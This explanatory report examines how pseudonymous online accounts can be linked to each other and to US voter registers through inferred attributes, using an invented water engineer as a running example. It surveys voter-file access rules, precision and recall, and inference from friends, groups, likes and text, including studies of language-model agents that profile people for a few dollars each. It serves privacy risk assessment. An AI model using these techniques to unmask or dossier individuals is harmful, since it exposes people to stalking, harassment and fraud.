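# Linking online accounts to each other and to voter records through inferred attributes

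## What it means to link accounts and records

Record linkage means deciding whether two records describe the same person. Statistical offices and hospitals use it to merge their files. It can also link people's online accounts to each other and to official voter records, even when an account gives no name or address. A stranger can often estimate someone's age, occupation or home city from their posts and friends, and use those estimates in place of the missing details.

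Nora Vesely is an invented person, a 41-year-old water engineer in the invented city of Calder Mills. On a professional network, she has a profile under her own name that lists her employer, her job title and the year of her degree. On a large forum, she has posted for nine years as saltmarsh_kite, mostly about kites, but also about her epilepsy medication and a manager who she thinks is withholding a contamination report. She has never given the forum her name or her city. She also votes, so the voter register has an entry for her. The entry has the same fields as the register of a northeastern US city that Minkus, Ding and colleagues examined in *The City Privacy Attack* (2015).

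| Fact about Nora | Professional profile | Forum account | Voter register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Full name | Absent | Full name |
| Work | Employer and job title | Hints | Absent |
| Age | Rough, from year of degree | Rough, from remarks | Exact date of birth |
| Home | City | Hints | Street address |
| Party | Absent | Hints | Stated |
| Epilepsy | Absent | Stated | Absent |
| Dispute with manager | Absent | Stated, without names | Absent |

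Joining the three puts every row into a composite profile, a record that combines data on one person from several sources. With it, Nora's manager can learn who has been writing about the report, and a stranger she has annoyed on the forum can get her street address. A composite profile can also include people who never signed up for anything. Minkus and colleagues describe a data broker matching a mother's voter register entry to her Facebook account. If she has posted public photographs of her children, the broker can then link a home address to her daughter in elementary school.

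### The terms, applied to Nora

Linking two records or accounts means deciding that they belong to the same person, and that decision can be wrong. If two women named Nora Vesely live in Calder Mills and a broker attaches one's professional profile to the other's voter register entry, the broker has still made a link, and the error may affect both women.

A pseudonymous account, such as saltmarsh_kite, has a lasting name that is not the holder's real name. A single unsigned comment gives a reader few details about its writer, but details accumulate over nine years of posts under one name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that the chance of a link rises with each detail a person posts. Re-identification means attaching a real identity to a record or account that carried none. It reverses de-identification, which *De-Identifying Government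 Datasets*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines as removing the association between identifying data and the person concerned. Nora's posts were never de-identified, because she left her name off them from the start, but anyone who attaches her name to them has still re-identified her.

Quasi-identifiers make linking possible. These are attributes, such as a birth date, a postcode or an employer, that can identify a person in combination but not alone. In the best-known case, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used a few of them to find the hospital record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts.

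People state some quasi-identifiers openly. Others are inferred attributes, which somebody estimates from other data. Nora once wrote that she was a year into her first job when the banks failed in 2008, which puts her at about forty. She also complained about a bridge closure that held up traffic only in Calder Mills, which suggests that she lives there. The clue may even come from somebody else's account. In *Sherlock Holmes's Evil Twin*, Friedland, Maier and colleagues describe a traveler who avoids posting a picture of the Eiffel Tower but posts one of a companion who has just announced on Twitter where he is.

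The only stated information that the forum account and the register entry have in common is what Nora lets slip about her politics. The description "about forty, lives in Calder Mills" fits both, but it probably also fits several hundred other women. Her professional profile connects the two because it shares a line of work with the forum account and a name with the register. The likely route to her street address therefore goes from the forum to the profile, then from the profile to the register. If nine in ten links are correct at each step and the errors are independent, about eight in ten complete chains are correct (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

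To say how well any of this works, one needs a few quantities. Suppose an assessor at Nora's water utility wants to know how easily an outsider could find the staff's forum accounts. The utility has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 use the forum, and the forum has 50,000 accounts. Those 50,000 are the candidate pool, the set of accounts or records among which someone seeks a match. The base rate, the share of people searched for who are in the pool at all, is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The assessor's method proposes an account for 100 employees and abstains on the rest, and 90 of the proposals are right. Then:

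- Precision, the share of declared matches that are correct, is 90/100, or 90%.
- Recall, the share of true matches that the method finds, is 90/200, or 45%.

A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. A larger pool of candidates makes matching harder. If one of two candidates is right, a random guess succeeds half the time, as Lermen and colleagues point out, but with 10,000 candidates its chance is 1 in 10,000. A low base rate hurts precision in particular, because any account guessed for an employee who has none is wrong.

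The assessor can compute these figures only with ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which matches are correct, which might come from employees who volunteered the names of their accounts. Published studies do not always have ground truth, and they do not all use the terms the same way. Minkus and colleagues had none, and they used "precision" to mean the share of matches that were one-to-one. That share can include wrong matches, because an account can be the only match for a voter and still belong to someone else.

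### Three tasks that share a name

Researchers often use "deanonymization" for three different tasks. Lermen and colleagues test all three, assuming a different adversary for each.

Linking two accounts means deciding that the same person holds both, which doesn't require knowing the person's name. If Nora also reviewed films under a second pseudonym, somebody could link the reviews to her forum posts and still not know who she was. Those who link accounts typically want to know more about a user or customer. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, have long combined bankruptcy filings, voter registrations, purchases and warranty cards. Minkus and colleagues list employers, dating sites, political parties and college recruiters as possible buyers. Lermen and colleagues expect companies to link forum posts to customer profiles for advertising.

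Naming a pseudonymous account means starting with the account, here saltmarsh_kite, and looking for its owner, Nora. Doxxers do this to expose people by publishing their identities. Police do it to suspects, and a government can do it to a dissident or a journalist's source. In Nora's case, the most obvious person to try it is her manager.

Finding a named person's accounts is the reverse task, going from Nora to saltmarsh_kite. Stalkers do this, as do employers before they hire and people before a first date. Friedland and colleagues add burglars who want to know when a house is empty and spies who want to know which employee has debts. A fraudster who has found the accounts can write a phishing message that mentions the target's friends, birth date and street.

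Work with voter registers mostly does this last task in bulk, starting from a list of names and looking for the accounts. Campaigns do it to send voters tailored messages. Minkus and colleagues note that unmatched accounts are useful to campaigns too, because a local account with no register entry may belong to someone worth signing up to vote. That inference depends on the method's recall. If recall is 45%, most users who seem unregistered could be registered voters whom the method missed. Social scientists match accounts to registers because a register supplies what an account usually lacks, such as age and party. Pablo Barberá, for example, matched Ohio's voter records to Twitter accounts by full name and county and threw out every duplicate.

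Confusing the tasks leads to bad estimates of risk, because a success rate on one task is little guide to success on another. When somebody tries to name saltmarsh_kite, a person behind the account certainly exists, but the pool may be everyone who reads English. A search for Nora's forum account is limited to one forum, but she might not have an account there, in which case a method that never abstains will attribute a stranger's account to her. Linking two accounts is the mildest of the tasks unless one account carries a real name, in which case the link also names the person behind the other.

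How much precision an actor needs depends on whom they are targeting. Friedland and colleagues distinguish actors who pursue one particular person, those who want the easiest few targets in a large group, and those who want everybody. In their invented example of the second kind, a woman looks for company employees she might tempt or blackmail into giving up secrets. Her software is wrong 99 times in 100, but she spends a minute checking each candidate by hand and still finds three or four good ones a day. A broker who profiles a whole city cannot check by hand, so the errors stay in the product. Poor precision should therefore reassure an assessor somewhat about people whom brokers profile in bulk, but very little about people whom a stalker or a blackmailer might target.

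### Practical obscurity

Nora's forum posts have been public for nine years. Her manager didn't connect them to her because it would have taken too much work to read them, guess her city and trade, and check the guess against real people. This protection, which comes from the effort needed to find and combine information, is called practical obscurity.

The phrase entered American law in 1989, when the U.S. Supreme Court adopted it from the government's side in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. Journalists had asked the FBI for the rap sheet, or compiled criminal history, of Charles Medico. They argued that he had almost no privacy interest in it because the events it summarized had already been public. The Court called this a "cramped notion of personal privacy". It saw a vast difference between records that might be found through a diligent search of courthouses, county archives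 and police stations and a single computerized summary. A compilation's effect on privacy, it wrote, "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under Supreme Court's Reporters Committee*, a note for federal agencies, reads the decision as letting them withhold rap sheets as a category.

The ruling helps Nora less than its language suggests. It concerns what federal agencies must release under the Freedom of Information Act, and in a footnote the Court distinguished that question from whether a person can sue for invasion of privacy or claim protection under the Constitution. It doesn't limit a broker who compiles her profile from public sources.

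So people have mostly relied on linking being too expensive to be worthwhile. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and is worth *g* to the person who makes it, the attempt pays when *p* × *g* > *c*. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fraudster makes $40 on average from a victim whose accounts and address are known, and that one attempt in four finds them. The expected return is $10. An investigator who needs six hours at $50 an hour costs $300, so the fraudster would lose money by hiring one. If an attempt costs $4, it pays for nearly every member of the forum. Obscurity never protected people very well from someone with a strong personal motive, such as an obsessive former partner who may be willing to spend any number of evenings finding Nora.

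The lower price is roughly the current one. Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each profile they tried to name, using a language model agent that searches, reads and uses tools over many steps with little supervision. The agent is cheaper than a skilled investigator, which is enough for the inequality above, though they do not think it notices anything such an investigator would miss. Their price is per attempt, and by their own account the test profiles were much easier than most pseudonymous accounts, so the cost per success against careful people must be higher. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of full dossiers, reports that agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost.

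Cheaper attempts to identify people have a legal consequence in Europe. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued draft guidelines on when data stop being personal. *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, explains that data may count as anonymous under the draft if identifying someone would take disproportionate time, cost or effort. It seems to follow that the same dataset could qualify when an attempt costs $300 but not when it costs $4. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that links based on probability or inference count too, not only exact matches. Nora's forum account, which can be linked to her only through probability and inference, is the kind of case the draft is meant to cover.

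### The questions an assessor must answer

The group at risk might be a utility's staff, a forum's members or a city's voters. For any such group, an assessor can take the following questions in order, since each answer limits how much the later questions matter.

1. Which registers can somebody join to these accounts? If the register of Calder Mills left out street addresses and birth dates, a correct match would add little to what Nora's professional profile already contains.
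2. What can somebody infer about people who stated nothing? Friends, posts and habits all bear on this, and so do other people's accounts.
3. How unique are people once somebody combines those attributes? A woman of about forty in Calder Mills is one of hundreds. A woman of about forty in Calder Mills who works on water pumps and builds kites may be the only one.
4. How reliable are the matches? The assessor needs precision and recall for the right task, at the pool size and base rate that a real actor would face.
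5. What harm follows? Correct matches expose the person, and false ones can send a harasser to the wrong Nora Vesely's door.
6. What reduces the risk, and what does the remedy cost the campaigns, researchers and forum members who have good reasons to want the data open?

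## What voter registers contain and who can obtain them

Every US state except North Dakota requires people to register before they vote, and federal law requires each state to keep the registrations in one central list. The registration form asks for a name, an address, a date of birth and an identifying number, often from a driver's license or Social Security card. Many states also ask for a phone number, email address, party, gender or race, according to *Voter Roll Privacy* (2024), an overview from the federal Election Assistance Commission. After an election, officials add to the person's voter history, which shows whether they voted and sometimes whether it was by mail or in person.

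No register contains anyone's choice of candidate, because the ballot is secret. A county that publishes individual anonymous ballots can still expose a few voters' choices, for instance when everyone in a small precinct voted the same way. Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023) found in *Privacy Violations in Election Results* that publishing the ballots from the 2020 election in Maricopa County, Arizona, would reveal none of the choices of 99.83% of voters.

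### What each state releases

States release only part of what they collect, and which part varies by state. The table shows what a stranger could get about a voter such as Nora in seven states, according to the commission's January 2023 survey of state rules.

| State | Who may get the list | Age or birth date | Party | Other fields besides name and address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Anyone | Full date | Not listed | Registration number |
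| Pennsylvania | Any registered voter in the state | Full date | Not listed | Voter history |
| North Carolina | Anyone | Age | Yes | Sex, race, voter history |
| Michigan | Anyone | Year | Not listed | None listed |
| Arizona | Parties; the public may inspect it at election offices | Year | Yes | Phone, occupation, voter history |
| Alaska | Anyone | None | Yes | None listed |
| Massachusetts | Party and campaign committees, and others the state designates | None | Not listed | None listed |

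A stranger can use a released birth date to check whether a voter entry fits an account, and if the match is right, also learns the account holder's birth date. Nora's remarks on the forum suggest she is about forty. A stranger could use that estimate to rule out most of the women in her city if she lived in Texas or Michigan, but none if she lived in Alaska, where the list doesn't include ages.

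An assessor should check a current copy of the file as well as surveys. The commission's entry for Delaware lists phone numbers both among the fields the public may receive and among those closed to inspection. Its entry for North Carolina doesn't mention phone numbers, but a 2026 analysis, described below, found them for many voters there.

The most dangerous fields have become harder to get. In a 2004 California Voter Foundation survey that Minkus and colleagues reproduce, one state shared Social Security numbers and five shared driver's license numbers. By August 2022, no state included either in the lists it gave or sold to others, according to the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS, 2022), whose members run elections in most states.

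### Who can get a copy, and at what price

In twenty-one states and Washington, D.C., practically anyone can get the voter file, and the only use any of them forbids is commercial. Fifteen other states let anyone request the file but limit its use further, for example by banning advertising or posting the list online. Two states restrict who may request it, and twelve restrict both who may request it and how it may be used. These counts are from July 2026 and come from Ballotpedia's *Twenty-one states and D.C. have open availability of voter files* (2026).

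Price is rarely an obstacle to obtaining a voter register. Eight states charge qualified requesters nothing, and thirty states and Washington, D.C., charge at most $1,000. Ten charge a maximum of between $1,001 and $10,000, and only one charges more. At $1,000, the list for a state with five million voters costs a fiftieth of a cent per person. Minkus and colleagues paid $35 for their city's register on a CD. The register therefore adds almost nothing to *c*, the cost of an attempt in the inequality from the previous section.

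Some rules hinder bulk matching but not a search for one person. Illinois and New Hampshire, for example, let members of the public read the statewide list on a screen at a state office but forbid them to copy it, so a stalker can still look up someone's address.

Limits on use are hard to enforce once the file leaves the election office. NASS acknowledges that officials cannot control how third parties spread or protect the data. Pennsylvania has had to go before a federal appeals court to defend its limits on posting voter data online. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) urged the judges to uphold them.

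Restricting who receives a voter list may do little to protect it, as a case in Alberta, Canada, shows. In spring 2026 a separatist group, the Centurion Project, put a searchable database of 2.9 million voters online. OpenMedia's *Alberta’s massive voter data breach is just the beginning* (2026) reports that the data came from a list that the Republican Party of Alberta had obtained legitimately. The election agency got a court order to take the database down, but the province's privacy commissioner may have no power to act because Alberta's private-sector privacy law exempts political parties. The agency plants fake names in the lists it hands out so that it can trace leaks, according to Tech Newsday's *Alberta voter data leak exposes millions through political list misuse*. In the twenty-one open US states, the group could have requested the list directly.

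### What commercial voter files add

Companies that sell commercial voter files collect the state registers and put them into one format. They then add consumer data from other companies and estimates of whatever the state lists lack. The core of these files is still the public voting record, and Pew Research Center (2018) notes that people may not know this record is public.

*DomainDemo* (2025) describes a 2017 voter file from the vendor TargetSmart, which Yang, Goel and colleagues had matched to Twitter accounts. The file had no party registration for 20 states, where 42.7% of the Twitter users in their study lived. TargetSmart also estimates the probability that a person votes Democratic, and does so for people in every state. It recommends counting people below 0.35 as Republicans, those above 0.65 as Democrats and the rest as independents.

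Suppose Nora lived in one of those 20 states and the model gave her a score of 0.7. A buyer who followed the thresholds would record her as a Democrat. If the model is well calibrated, three in ten people with her score don't vote Democratic.

TargetSmart infers race too, for most states. Voters' own statements of race are available in only six: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has used those six to measure the errors of a common method of estimating race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method combines a person's surname with the place where they live:

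P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose that 60% of Americans with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that a neighborhood is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's white residents and 6 in 100,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying the surname and neighborhood figures for each group gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black. Since 2.4 is 80% of the total, someone with that surname in that neighborhood has an estimated 80% chance of being Black. The formula assumes that, within each racial group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live there. Even if that holds, a file that records everyone with that surname in that neighborhood as Black will misclassify one in five of them.

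Brokers do not have to mark a person's party or race as an estimate when they add it to a composite profile. An assessor who finds either one in a profile should check whether the voter's state records it in its register.

### How complete and accurate the registers are

A register leaves out everyone who has not registered, including almost all noncitizens and children. It also goes out of date when people move. If Nora leaves Calder Mills for another state, her old entry stays until officials learn that she has gone, and she may have entries in both states for a time. Someone who correctly matches her account to the old entry gets an address where other people now live.

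Outdated entries may be common. Minkus and colleagues' figures for their city imply a register of about 55,000 entries for about 70,000 residents. If three-quarters of the residents were adults, roughly the national share, the register had more entries than the city had adults, even though some adults can't vote and others never register. The population figure came from the 2010 census, so growth since then could explain part of the excess.

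Clearing out old entries causes other errors. In June 2024 Ohio announced that it would remove 158,857 registrations. Sweeney and Visnaw, in *Measuring Mistakes*, found that 1 to 1.5% of the removals were wrong, or roughly 1,600 to 2,400 people. This rate covers only the removed registrations, so it doesn't measure how many outdated entries remained.

Commercial data are a poor tool for finding such errors. In 2021 the technology firm Cyber Ninjas used them to check Maricopa County's register and alleged problems with 34,278 records. County staff reviewed them all and agreed that 37 had problems, or roughly one in 900. The figures come from the official who oversaw the county's response, writing for the Cato Institute (2026). The county was defending its own work, but the firm's method would look reliable only if staff had misjudged thousands of records. The official blames the firm's use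 of commercial data and its failure to match records on consistent, unique identifiers.

### Kenney's analysis of two counties

In 2026 Noah Kenney, founder of the consultancy Digital 520, tested how easily someone could combine public voter files from Travis County, Texas, and Robeson County, North Carolina, with other datasets. He matched 52% of contributors in federal campaign finance data to identifiable voter records in Texas, according to SC Media's *Public voter data poses privacy risks, analysis finds*.

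Contribution records already include the donor's name, so these matches link two named records and do not re-identify an anonymous one. They are still useful to a broker because contribution records usually list an employer and occupation, which the Texas register lacks. For someone like Nora, a donation could let a broker connect her line of work to her home address without using the professional profile.

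The 52% is a match rate, which differs from both precision and recall. Suppose 80 of 100 donors are on the register, and a method declares 52 matches, 47 of them correct. The match rate is 52%, precision is 47/52, or 90%, and recall is 47/80, or 59%. If only 30 of the matches were correct, the match rate would still be 52%, but precision would fall to 58%. A father and son who share a name and address could easily cause false matches.

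Kenney also found that a name and ZIP code together single out a high percentage of voters. That helps a stranger who has Nora's name from her professional profile, but it is much less useful for saltmarsh_kite, which has no name attached. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere and Eitan Hersh found that without a name, birth year, gender and five-digit ZIP code singled out only 0.42% of people in the Texas voter file, according to Election Updates, a blog at the California Institute of Technology.

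Voter history may be more revealing. Kenney found that it can act as a unique identifier. This is plausible because ten elections allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns of voting and not voting, although many people share the most common ones. A forum user who mentions voting in a low-turnout local election but missing the presidential one reveals a rare pattern. Kenney also warns that the special postal codes for military mail can expose the families of deployed service members.

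Travis County contains the city of Austin, and Robeson County is largely rural. Two counties in two states with fairly open files can't represent the country, and the 52% figure should not be applied to Alaska or Massachusetts, where the lists contain less. But an assessor could run the same kind of test on the voter file that covers the group at risk.

### The federal government's collection of state lists

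In fall 2025 the US Justice Department began asking all 50 states for their unredacted voter rolls, including the fields that states withhold from everyone else. The department says it is checking that states maintain their lists as federal law requires. EPIC's *Defending Privacy Has Been Essential to the Fight*, from November 2026, describes the project as an illegal search for supposed fraud by noncitizens.

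Many states refused the Justice Department's demands for their voter lists. By October 2026 the department had sued 30 states and Washington, D.C., and judges had thrown out the vast majority of the cases, according to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026). In June, an appeals court refused to give the department Michigan's unredacted data. Childers's *DOJ ends winless in voter roll crusade* (November 10, 2026) reported that the last district court to rule had rejected the demand for Delaware's list, leaving the department without a win. Childers writes for Democracy Docket, a site that opposes the department's campaign. Higher courts could still change the outcome, and Harding's *Trump admin loses again in bid for Michigan voter rolls* (2026) notes that the Michigan case might reach the Supreme Court.

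Allies of the administration at the Republican National Committee have also sued Hawaii and New Jersey under those states' public records laws, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative's *Can the federal government force states to hand over citizens voter information*.

The Justice Department's defeats don't affect the lists that states gave it willingly. Texas handed over data on more than 18 million voters, including partial Social Security numbers, as Votebeat's *Texas shares entire voter registration list with the Trump administration* (2026) reported in January. By April the department said it had the rolls of 17 states, most of them led by Republicans, and it planned to share them with the Department of Homeland Security. OPB's *As DOJ prepares to share state voter data with DHS* (2026) found that the Justice Department had not published the notices and privacy assessments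 that federal law requires. In October a lawsuit alleged that Homeland Security had collected sensitive information on Kentucky's voters. *Kentucky voter privacy at center of lawsuit over federal data collection* (Czar, 2026) reports concern that this information could be used for immigration enforcement.

Partial Social Security numbers make matching much more reliable. Two people who share a name and a birth date have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of also sharing the last four digits. But a correct match can still lead to a false conclusion if the other database is out of date. For example, someone who became a citizen last year may still appear as a noncitizen in an older federal file.

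States have already seen such errors when checking voters against SAVE, a Homeland Security system for verifying immigration status. In Travis County, the check flagged 97 people as potential noncitizens, but Votebeat (2026) reports that 11 of them had already given the state proof of citizenship. Precision was therefore at most 89% (86/97), before anyone had investigated the other 86. The Cato Institute notes that more than half of the voters flagged in Boone County were wrongly identified.

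The Justice Department has also produced a list of 20,000 "likely" noncitizens registered in California. Election officials in Los Angeles County called it "unreliable" after a preliminary analysis. Some people on it appear to have been born in the United States, according to Parks and Joffe-Block (2026, *Some on DOJ's 20,000 "likely" noncitizen list in Calif*).

Mistakes of this kind are likely when few of the people on a register are noncitizens. Suppose a register has a million entries, 100 of which belong to noncitizens, and a check catches all 100 but wrongly flags one citizen in 1,000. It will flag about 1,000 citizens, so only about 9% of the people flagged will be noncitizens.

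For most groups, the federal collection doesn't change what a stranger, employer or broker can buy. It matters a great deal to people with reason to fear the government, such as a journalist's sources or the relatives of immigrants. For them, an assessor in one of the 17 states should assume that federal officials may also have the withheld fields.

### The argument over public lists

The best case for open registers is that outsiders can check them. Protect Democracy's *Why is voter registration data public?* cites Zimbabwe, where critics complain that the government does not make the voter file available. Nobody outside that government can be sure that the rolls are complete and accurate, and opposition parties struggle to campaign without them. Protect Democracy also argues that public copies deter hackers who might delete or alter entries. A party with last month's copy could notice if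 someone deleted 10,000 voters. Foreign actors breached, or tried to breach, some states' registration systems before the 2016 election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Voter Registration Records and List Maintenance for Federal Elections*.

Campaigns use voter registers to find voters, and some states use them to fill jury pools. Researchers use them to study who votes and to test how well officials do their work, as Sweeney and Visnaw did in Ohio.

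People who want to vote have little choice about being on the voter register. Most states can hide the details of some people at risk, such as victims of domestic abuse, but other voters may have their home addresses published. Pew Research Center found that Americans have little confidence in the security of the personal data that businesses and government hold.

Both sides can agree to withhold some fields, such as Nora's phone number, which an outsider doesn't need to check whether the rolls are accurate. Birth dates are harder to agree on. Ansolabehere and Hersh found that a full name, gender, birth date and address identify a voter almost perfectly in any other dataset that contains them. An auditor needs that precision to tell whether two entries for Nora Vesely are one woman registered twice or two women with the same name, and a broker needs it to attach the right Nora's address to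 an account. Releasing only the birth year makes both jobs harder, though it would still separate two Noras born in different years.

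## How undisclosed attributes are inferred from social networks

An outsider who wants to compare an account with a voter register can try to estimate the missing attributes from friends, groups, likes, names and posts. A method that works well for one attribute often fails for another.

### Friends

People tend to befriend people like themselves, a pattern called homophily. The simplest estimate of a hidden attribute is therefore the share of a person's friends who have it. Zheleva and Getoor (2009), in *To Join or Not to Join*, tested this estimate on several social networks. For a person's city, it is:

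P(city is *c*) = (friends who publicly state *c*) / (friends who publicly state any city)

Suppose that Nora's forum lets members list their friends. As saltmarsh_kite she has six, and she hides both her friend list and her city.

| Nora's friend | Friend's own list | City stated |
|---|---|---|
| Amir | Public | Calder Mills |
| Beth | Public | Calder Mills |
| Chidi | Public | Calder Mills |
| Dana | Public | Port Ansel |
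| Emil | Public | None |
| Farah | Hidden | Calder Mills |

Nora appears on five public friend lists. Farah hides her list too, so an outsider can't see her friendship with Nora. Of the five visible friends, four state a city and three of those state Calder Mills, which gives an estimate of 75%.

The outsider can also estimate Emil's city from his friends. If most of them live in Calder Mills, Emil probably does too, and Nora's figure rises to 4/5. Zheleva and Getoor tested a version of this method that repeatedly updates each person's estimate using everyone else's. Its weakness is that a mistake about Emil's city is then used as evidence about Nora's.

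Hiding her list protected only one of Nora's six friendships. Zheleva and Getoor noted this leak on Facebook, and Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, likewise assume that an outsider learns of a friendship if either side's list is public. Neither paper measured how often that happens, but a rough calculation is possible. If a person has *n* friends, and each independently keeps a public list with probability *q*, the chance that at least one friendship is visible is:

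1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With six friends and *q* at one half, the chance that at least one friendship is visible is 98%, and on average three of the six are visible. If only one friend in five has a public list, the chance is still 74%. Private people may befriend other private people, which would make fewer friendships visible. The outsider also has to collect the lists of people who might know Nora, which takes more work than opening her page.

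Knowing someone's friends is not always enough to infer their undisclosed attributes. Zheleva and Getoor treated half of 9,179 profiles on the photo-sharing site Flickr as private and tried to infer those users' countries. Guessing the most common country for everyone was right 27.7% of the time, and predicting from the share of a user's friends in each country was right 28.4% of the time. Only 23.5% of the friendships joined two people from the same country, so homophily was too weak to help much. Among first-year students at a small college, the same method predicted gender and political views no better than guessing the most common value.

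Treating each friend as a separate clue worked much better. Suppose a kite shop has a forum account that states no city, so it adds nothing to a simple share of a user's friends who state each city. If most of the shop's friends who do state a city live in Calder Mills, a classifier trained on those users can learn that being friends with the shop points to Calder Mills. This approach found the right country for 56.5% of the Flickr users and the right gender for 68.6% of the students, against 50% by guessing. It still did not clearly succeed with political views, at 58.1% against a baseline of 56.5%.

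The 75% for Nora is therefore a share of four people, and her real chance of living in Calder Mills could be very different. Members of a kite forum might befriend each other over kites, regardless of where they live. An assessor can test the method on members who state their city and count how often it is right.

### Groups

In most of Zheleva and Getoor's tests, group memberships revealed more about users' undisclosed attributes than friendships did. They correctly inferred the country of 63.5% of the Flickr users from group memberships alone, and adding friendship data made no significant difference. At the time, neither Flickr nor Facebook let users hide their membership in a public group.

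Some groups are much more informative than others. Zheleva and Getoor measured how mixed a group is by its entropy, where *p*ᵢ is the share of members with known values who have value *i*:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If everyone in a group lives in the same place, the group's entropy is zero. If nine of an allotment society's ten members live in Calder Mills and the other lives in Port Ansel, its entropy is about 0.47 bits. A national kite club spread evenly over ten cities has an entropy of 3.3 bits, so membership is almost no help in inferring where someone lives.

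When Zheleva and Getoor kept only groups with an entropy below 0.5 and enough public profiles, accuracy on Flickr rose to 83.6%, but only about half of the private users belonged to any such group. A group's name may not reveal why the group is informative. One useful group was called "::PONX::", which is the title of a Mexican magazine. Based on this group, the researchers concluded that a user who claimed to be from all over the world was most likely from Mexico.

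The method predicted the students' political views correctly 45.2% of the time, well below the 56.5% from always guessing the most common view. The Facebook data contained no real groups, so the researchers used favorite books, films and music instead, and these may have had little to do with the students' politics.

### Likes and other behavior

Facebook Likes can reveal attributes that the liked pages never mention. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) studied over 58,000 volunteers who had shared their Likes, demographic details and psychological test results. Using the Likes, a statistical model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases, gay from straight men in 88%, and African Americans from white Americans in 95%.

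These percentages measure how often the model ranks a pair of people correctly. Given one gay man and one straight man, it scores the gay man higher 88% of the time. The share of men it labels gay who are actually gay can be much lower. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 men are gay, and that a cutoff flags 65% of the gay men and 10% of the straight men, which is consistent with ranking about 88% of pairs correctly. The model then flags 325 gay men and 950 straight men, so about three in four of the men it flags are straight.

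Income is harder to predict. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of at most 0.43 between the actual incomes of 2,623 Americans and the incomes predicted from their Likes and status updates. The predictions therefore accounted for at most about 18% of the variation in income. They could help an advertiser choose an audience, but they are weak evidence about whether an account belongs to a particular person.

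Gong and Liu combined data on friends and behavior, using 1.1 million users of the social network Google+ and the reviews they had left on Google's app store. Apps can reveal a user's city because some are popular only in certain places. The method gives the target a fixed number of votes and passes them through the network, so that people who share many friends, reviewed items or stated attributes with the target receive the most. It then divides each person's votes equally among the cities on their profile. Suppose one person has six votes and lists Calder Mills and Port Ansel, while another has four votes and lists only Calder Mills. Calder Mills gets seven votes and Port Ansel gets three, so the method infers that the target has lived in Calder Mills.

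For 57% of users, the method correctly inferred cities where they had lived. When Gong and Liu kept only the half of users with the highest-confidence inferences, it was right for over 90% of them, which means it was right for at most about a quarter of the rest. Someone who wants the easiest targets can work from the high-confidence half, but the method is much less useful for finding a particular person, who may not be in that half.

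Other fields on a person's profile can also reveal a hidden one. In *Understanding Site-Based Inference Potential for Identifying Hidden Attributes*, Moore, Wei and colleagues collected nearly 180,000 public profiles from LinkedIn and Google+ and looked for combinations of values that often occur together. If most people who list a certain set of skills work in water treatment, someone who lists those skills but hides their industry probably does too. Some attributes were much easier to predict than others. Nora can't prevent this by hiding her industry, because the pattern comes from people who show theirs.

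### Names and neighborhoods

The formula that infers race from surname and neighborhood misclassifies some groups more than others. In the earlier example, a file that recorded only the likelier race labeled everyone with that surname in the neighborhood as Black, which was wrong for the one in five who were white. In a neighborhood where the formula rated white as likelier, the file would misclassify Black residents instead.

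Language models also use names. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) created 48 artificial Twitter accounts, 21 of which the platform suspended. Suspended accounts showed only a name and a picture, but the models guessed gender and politics about as well for these accounts as for accounts they could read in full. The researchers concluded that the models guessed gender mainly from names. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a fluent answer about someone's politics may be based on little more than a name and a picture.

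### What people write

Researchers had estimated writers' age and gender from text for years before language models could do it, usually by training a classifier for each attribute. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that a general language model could infer many attributes without special training. One of their examples is a comment about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn". The writer never names a city, but OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred Melbourne, which is associated with the maneuver.

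Researchers tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They first read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could tell about eight attributes, using search engines for difficult cases. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time. When the researchers removed the place names and other direct references that a commercial anonymization tool could detect, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, down from 86%. Much of the evidence was therefore in indirect clues such as local phrases.

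*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoProfiler, a system that automates the whole process. It divides the work among four agents that plan, collect posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. It reads ten posts at a time and updates the profile as it goes. In one example, it found a clue to a user's height in a discussion of whether he would fit into a small sports car. In tests on Twitter accounts, profiling each person with GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and cost about $0.59, compared with roughly an hour for a human.

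The table compares GPT-4's accuracy on the real Reddit profiles with AutoProfiler's on SynthPAI, a set of artificial profiles whose attributes are known.

| Attribute | GPT-4, real posts (Staab and colleagues) | AutoProfiler with GPT-5, artificial posts (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 92.5% |
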